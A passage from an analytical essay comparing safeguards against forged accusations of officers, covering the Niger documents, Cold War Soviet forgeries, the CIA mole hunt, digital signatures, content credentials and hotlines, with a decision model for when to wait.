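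The IAEA's finding came less than two weeks before the invasion and did not prevent it. The uranium claim was also not essential to the case for war. Of the American agencies, only the Energy Department had relied on it in the October estimate to conclude that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The episode is better evidence that an outside examiner can quickly determine whether a document is genuine. The inspectors did not work for Washington, and Niger's government gave them real letters for comparison. An autocrat would be unlikely to show foreigners his secret files, though he might allow an examiner from outside the agency that made the accusation.

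### Publicizing Soviet forgeries

In the early 1980s many American diplomats preferred to ignore Soviet forgeries rather than dignify them with a reply. Dennis Kux, a State Department official, thought the government should expose them. In 1981 he formed the Active Measures Working Group, a part-time committee named after the Soviet term for covert influence operations. Its members came from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and the US Information Agency, which handled public diplomacy.

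*Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) describes the group's method as "Report-Analyze-Publicize". American posts abroad sent in suspicious documents and news stories. Analysts examined them using a CIA database of earlier forgeries and help from defectors who had worked on such operations. The group then published what it could prove. The State Department distributed 14,000 copies of the group's first report, which was four pages long.

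The group's best-known success concerned a Soviet story that the US military had created the AIDS virus. The story first appeared in a pro-Soviet Indian newspaper in 1983, and media in more than 80 countries repeated it in 1987 alone. That October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained angrily to Secretary of State George Shultz about a report by the group refuting the story. Three days later the Soviet Union promised to disavow it. Gorbachev soon told the head of the US Information Agency that there would be no more disinformation.

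The timing suggests the report mattered, but Gorbachev also wanted arms agreements, and the United States was refusing to cooperate on AIDS research while the story continued. Schoen and Lamb concede that he might have made the same decision without the group, and that his promise did not end all Soviet disinformation.

Other measures of success are harder to interpret. The group detected 4 Soviet forgeries in 1980, then 7, 9 and 12 in the next three years. Schoen and Lamb take the increase as a sign that Moscow was trying harder, but some of it may reflect better reporting, because the group had told American posts to report every forgery they found. The study even gives the group some credit for a large rise in Soviet spending on disinformation, but it relies on insiders' estimates for the rise and offers no evidence that the group caused it. The Wilson Center's *Cold War Disinformation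 Campaign* also considers the group a success, but notes that it gave priority to overt disinformation.

A small example from Austria is more convincing. A publication there received a forged document, telephoned the US embassy before printing anything, and then reported the forgery as Soviet disinformation. The call was enough to stop the forgery from spreading. The group had spent years encouraging editors to make such calls, with fewer than 20 people working part-time and a cost of a few thousand dollars per report.

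This approach would do much less for an officer accused in a secret file. The group took on only cases it could prove with unclassified or declassified material, partly because the CIA feared exposing its sources. A ruler might gladly announce that a video of his general was an enemy's fake, but he would be slower to announce that his security service had received forged evidence against the general, because that would tell the whole army that the general was under suspicion. He could still privately warn his investigators about forgeries that had turned up elsewhere, much as the group warned editors.

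In the late 1980s one of the FBI officials who attended the group's meetings was Robert Hanssen, who was himself spying for Moscow.

### The mole hunt at the CIA

Services do contain traitors, such as Hanssen, and have to look for them. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, spent much of the 1960s looking for one. He relied heavily on Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in December 1961. According to an internal CIA history, Golitsyn provided several dozen leads pointing to American citizens, some of them supposedly inside the CIA. Investigations of the agency's staff peaked in 1964–65.

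Golitsyn was a real defector, and some of his information about Soviet spies in Europe proved valuable. But his clues about the supposed CIA mole were vague. He believed, for instance, that the mole's name began with K and that the mole had worked in Germany. Suppose a service has 10,000 employees, 4 percent have surnames beginning with K, and 10 percent of those have served in Germany. The clues then fit 40 people. If they are accurate and there is one mole, each of the 40 has a 2.5 percent chance of being guilty. If Golitsyn was mistaken, all 40 are innocent, and investigating them can only do harm.

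The prime suspect was Peter Karlow, a decorated veteran of the Second World War, who had to resign in 1963. According to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Cryptonym*, Angleton and his colleagues closely investigated fourteen officers and found no espionage. Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering* reports that the writer David Wise counted more than 120 people whose careers the hunt damaged or destroyed. Wise's count is hard to check. CIA's *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* warns that much of the writing about Angleton is contradictory or unverifiable, and some of his defenders still insist that he protected more than he harmed.

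None of this required a forged document. Angleton's staff let Golitsyn read CIA files to find further suspects, so his later leads partly reflected the files he had been given. When another KGB defector, Yuri Nosenko, contradicted him in 1964, Golitsyn and Angleton concluded that Moscow had sent Nosenko to mislead them. The CIA locked Nosenko up for more than three years before deciding that he was genuine. He was an independent source of advice, but the people conducting the hunt treated him as part of the plot. Because the hunt was secret, most suspects could not answer the case against them and stopped getting promotions or sensitive work.

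The CIA's director forced Angleton out in December 1974, as newspapers were exposing the agency's spying on Americans. The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) links his fall to the Senate investigation that followed, permanent intelligence committees in Congress, and a law requiring warrants for such spying. These reforms gave people outside the CIA some power to question it, but they came years after the mole hunt had wound down.

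Compensation came even later. Karlow received a secret payment in 1989, 26 years after he resigned, under legislation nicknamed the "Mole Relief Act". Deseret News reported that every officer who had suffered was paid. The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016) says only that "some" were, and that the number of victims and the sums were still unclear. The payments may have helped the victims, but they could not make up for the years of work the CIA had lost.

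American investigators made a similar mistake while looking for Hanssen. In the late 1990s the FBI became convinced that the spy was Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer, who spent about 18 months on leave. The FBI then bought a file on the spy from a former Russian intelligence officer. It included a tape of the spy's voice, and agents who expected to hear Kelley recognized Hanssen instead. Today they would have to ask whether someone had cloned Hanssen's voice, but the file also contained a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it.

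### Digital signatures and content credentials

Technical tools can't test a vague suspicion about a mole, but they are much more useful when a message appears to come from a particular person. A digital signature lets the recipient check who signed a message and whether anyone has altered it since. To create one, software first reduces the message to a number, often called its fingerprint, which changes if anyone edits a word. It then combines the fingerprint with a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key.

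A example with small numbers shows how the widely used RSA method works. Suppose that an order has the fingerprint 4, the commander's private key is 7, and the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. The signature is the remainder after dividing 4⁷ by 33, which is 16. A soldier who receives the order raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the fingerprint, so the order is genuine. If someone had changed the order and its fingerprint were now 5, the two numbers would not match.

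A forger needs the 7 to sign a false order. Anyone could work it out in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the method is secure only while factoring them remains impractical.

An army that signs its orders can treat an unsigned one as suspicious. If 1 percent of genuine orders and all forged ones lack a signature, a missing signature multiplies the odds of forgery by 100. The same test barely helps with a secret recording of a conspiracy, because plotters do not sign evidence against themselves. If 99 percent of genuine secret recordings and all forged ones are unsigned, a missing signature multiplies the odds of forgery by only about 1.01. A loyal general who signs all his official statements still cannot prove that he never said anything else.

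If someone stole an officer's private key, a forged message with his valid signature would look more damning than an unsigned one. If a ruler insists that the security service keep copies of officers' private keys, the service can sign any message in their names. A case in Turkey shows the risk of treating a technical trace as proof of what a person did. Turkish courts had treated use of the messaging app ByLock as evidence of belonging to the Gülen movement. In December 2017 prosecutors acknowledged that other apps had connected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their users' knowledge.

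Content credentials apply the same idea to photographs, video and audio. A camera or program attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. Gazis and colleagues explain that these records show where a file came from, rather than whether it looks fake. This avoids the trouble detectors have with unfamiliar generators.

By the end of 2025 Leica, Sony, Nikon and Google all sold cameras or phones that could sign pictures, but the systems had serious gaps. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user showed that one of its cameras could sign a picture it had not taken. A month later The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with content credentials to eight social platforms, and only one gave viewers any indication that it was artificial. Most older cameras cannot sign anything, and somebody secretly filming a meeting has good reason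 to avoid a device that records its own identity. A camera that is working properly can also sign a recording of actors, or of a deepfake playing on a screen.

In their 2026 survey, Gazis and colleagues recommend provenance checks for military users alongside forensic review and verification procedures at command level. They also discuss European Union rules that require disclosure of some synthetic media. Such rules may make ordinary fakes easier to identify, but a foreign intelligence service trying to frame a general will not label its forgeries.

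Armed forces have long authenticated their most important orders. American nuclear launch crews compare the codes in an order with sealed codes they already hold, which protects against forged orders far better than judging a voice by ear. But authenticating orders does not show what officers say elsewhere, and even senior officials use unofficial channels. In March 2025, members of the US cabinet discussed an imminent attack on Yemen on the commercial app Signal, in a group that accidentally included a journalist. After that, a supposed Signal conversation between generals would be hard to dismiss just because it was outside military networks.

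Most autocrats would welcome authenticated orders because such orders strengthen control from the top. But a ruler might mistakenly think a secure command system also protects him against forged accusations.

### Hotlines and promises of restraint

Rival governments can sometimes correct each other's mistakes before they lead to a military response. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship in the eastern Mediterranean. On 10 May 2025, senior Indian and Pakistani officers arranged a ceasefire over their military hotline.

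A hotline doesn't help if the other side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, had declined a call. Wei was later purged. If a government keeps removing its senior officers, its rivals may also not know whom to call.

An incident between India and Pakistan shows the value of an established channel. On 28 November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. The newspaper Dawn reported that Zardari's staff had put the call through without the usual checks and that Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then telephoned Mukherjee, who denied making the call. Pakistani officials still maintained for some time that it had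 come from a genuine Indian government number. The impostor relied on a plausible voice and a tense moment, and a third country with access to both sides helped establish what had happened.

This kind of check works when the person asked knows the answer, as Mukherjee knew whether he had called. A foreign government can also say where its aircraft are going, and sometimes provide evidence. But it cannot credibly vouch for a rival's general, because it would deny employing him even if he were its spy. Hotlines can therefore reduce the danger that a purge or forgery leads to war, but they are unlikely to save the accused officer.

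The United States and the Soviet Union once set up a channel specifically for complaints about disinformation. In September 1988 they agreed to meet regularly about false stories, and in November they agreed to fax each other complaints. Schoen and Lamb report that Soviet leaders wanted to keep these disputes out of the news. The channel let each government object privately, but there is little evidence of how much false material it stopped.

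*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) includes crisis hotlines and content provenance among the measures that could reduce mistrust over AI. Such measures are often voluntary, which makes them easier to agree on than a treaty but easier to abandon. Participants in the workshop that the paper reports on noted that states resist agreements that reveal much about their capabilities, as well as limits that they cannot be sure rivals will also accept.

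States could also promise not to forge evidence against one another's nuclear commanders, but no government is publicly known to have done so. The nearest proposals are broader or concern hacking rather than forgery. Byman and colleagues recommend that the United States and its allies consider a code of conduct for governments' use of deepfakes, based on existing international norms. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the United States, Russia and China agree not to break into one another's nuclear command networks.

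A narrower promise is attractive because a state benefits from competent control of its rival's nuclear weapons. If a forgery removed the commander most likely to question a false alarm, the forger's own cities would be in greater danger. But nobody could easily verify compliance, because intelligence services hide their forgeries, and a rival general or criminal group could frame a commander in a foreign service's style. The promise would also bind only the governments that made it. Its most realistic use may be inside those governments, where an official who opposed such an operation could cite a rule against it.

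A state could adopt that rule without waiting for its rivals. It would lose little if these forgeries are as dangerous as they seem, though its services might object that they were giving up a useful way to divide an enemy's command.

### Comparing the safeguards

The safeguards interrupt different steps between a forgery and wider damage. The judgements about autocrats in the last column are estimates, because there is no survey data from autocrats on the question.

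| Safeguard | Step it can interrupt | Record so far | Would a suspicious autocrat accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside examination of documents | Belief | Exposed the Niger letters in about a month | Rarely, if it means showing secret files to outsiders |
| Public exposure of foreign forgeries | Belief, and perhaps later forgeries | Alerted editors and embarrassed Moscow | Yes for enemy propaganda, less so for secret accusations |
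| Signed orders and secure channels | Belief in forged orders, not secret accusations | Long-established in nuclear forces | Readily |
| Content credentials | Belief | Useful for official recordings, but still patchy | Readily for his own speeches |
| A fresh inquiry by someone outside the original case | Belief and action | Ended the H122 arrests in Vietnam | Only if he trusts the investigator |
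| Hotlines | Wider damage | Helped limit some crises between states | Usually, though he may not answer |
| Suspension instead of arrest | Action and wider damage | Little direct evidence | Often, if he thinks he has time |

In several cases, people found problems with the evidence well before the resulting errors were corrected. Picquart identified the real author of the note in the Dreyfus case ten years before a court annulled the verdict, and critics of the Sledgehammer files found anachronisms about five years before the acquittals. INR doubted the Niger papers in October 2002, but the CIA did not recall its reports until April 2003. In contrast, Tran Dang Ninh in Vietnam and Stalin in 1930 cleared suspects without forensic tests, by comparing confessions or hearing the people involved.

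These cases support the idea that slow procedure and competing advice matter more than detection, but delay helps only when somebody independent uses the time to test the accusation. Slowness did not protect Angleton's victims, whose cases stayed with the same suspicious staff for years. China's eight-month inquiry into General Zhang Youxia gave nobody outside the system a chance to examine the evidence.

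Competing advisers can also make things worse, because rival security agencies may each try to impress the ruler by finding more traitors than the others. Advisers protect an accused officer only if they can be rewarded, or at least go unpunished, for saying that the evidence is weak. INR's analysts could disagree with the CIA without going to prison, yet even their warnings did not reach the people who needed them.

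Detection still matters. Proof of forgery helped to reverse both the Dreyfus and the Sledgehammer convictions, because courts that were finally willing to overturn them needed a reason they could put in writing. Without that proof, the accused would have had to depend on political favour alone.

The historical comparison also has a serious weakness, because a ruler who agrees to wait may already doubt the accusation. In that case, the officer may have survived because of the ruler's doubt rather than the delay. Stalin, for example, may have held a careful inquiry in 1930 because he did not yet want to destroy Tukhachevsky. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which a fixed rule forced reluctant rulers to wait, but such rules are scarce in the regimes where they would matter most.

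### When waiting helps real plotters

Governments have lost power by acting too slowly against disloyal officers. In early 1936 the Spanish government suspected several generals of disloyalty and sent them to distant posts instead of arresting them, including Francisco Franco to the Canary Islands and Emilio Mola to Pamplona. Mola organized a rising from Pamplona, and the prime minister, Santiago Casares Quiroga, discounted repeated warnings about it. In July Franco flew to Morocco and took command of Spain's best troops. The rising began a civil war that Franco won.

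Caution can also protect a spy. Aldrich Ames of the CIA sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and his information led to the execution of at least ten agents. Some former officers believe that the memory of Angleton's excesses made the agency reluctant to investigate its own staff.

Whether to wait depends on how likely the accusation is to be true and how much a plotter could do in the meantime. Let P be the chance that the officer is guilty, c the chance that a check would clear him if he is innocent, and k the chance that a real plot would succeed during the check. As before, M is the harm from leaving a plotter in place and F the harm from removing a loyal officer. If the check never clears a guilty officer, waiting is worthwhile as long as

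k < (1 − P)cF / (PM).

The suspicious leader in the earlier example considers a missed plotter nine times as harmful as a wrongful removal. When forgeries were rare, each suspect had a 62 percent chance of being guilty. If a check would clear half of innocent suspects, waiting for it was worthwhile only if the plot had less than about a 3 percent chance of succeeding during the check. After forgeries became common, the chance of guilt fell to 14 percent, and that threshold rose to about 34 percent.

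A leader who knows that forgeries are common has a stronger reason to wait, even if he fears a coup as much as before. A forger can counter this by making the danger look immediate, for instance with a message that sets the coup for midnight. The leader may then act without asking whether that message is his only reason for thinking the danger of waiting is high.

A partial safeguard is to remove a suspected officer's ability to act before deciding whether he is guilty. A ruler can suspend him on full pay, put a deputy in temporary command and secure the units near the capital while investigators check the evidence. Spain's government did too little of this and left Mola with troops and the freedom to organize. But officers in an army that has been purged repeatedly may see suspension as the first step toward arrest. Police arrested Tukhachevsky 12 days after his transfer in May 1937. An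 officer has more reason to accept suspension calmly if he has seen other suspects return to their commands.
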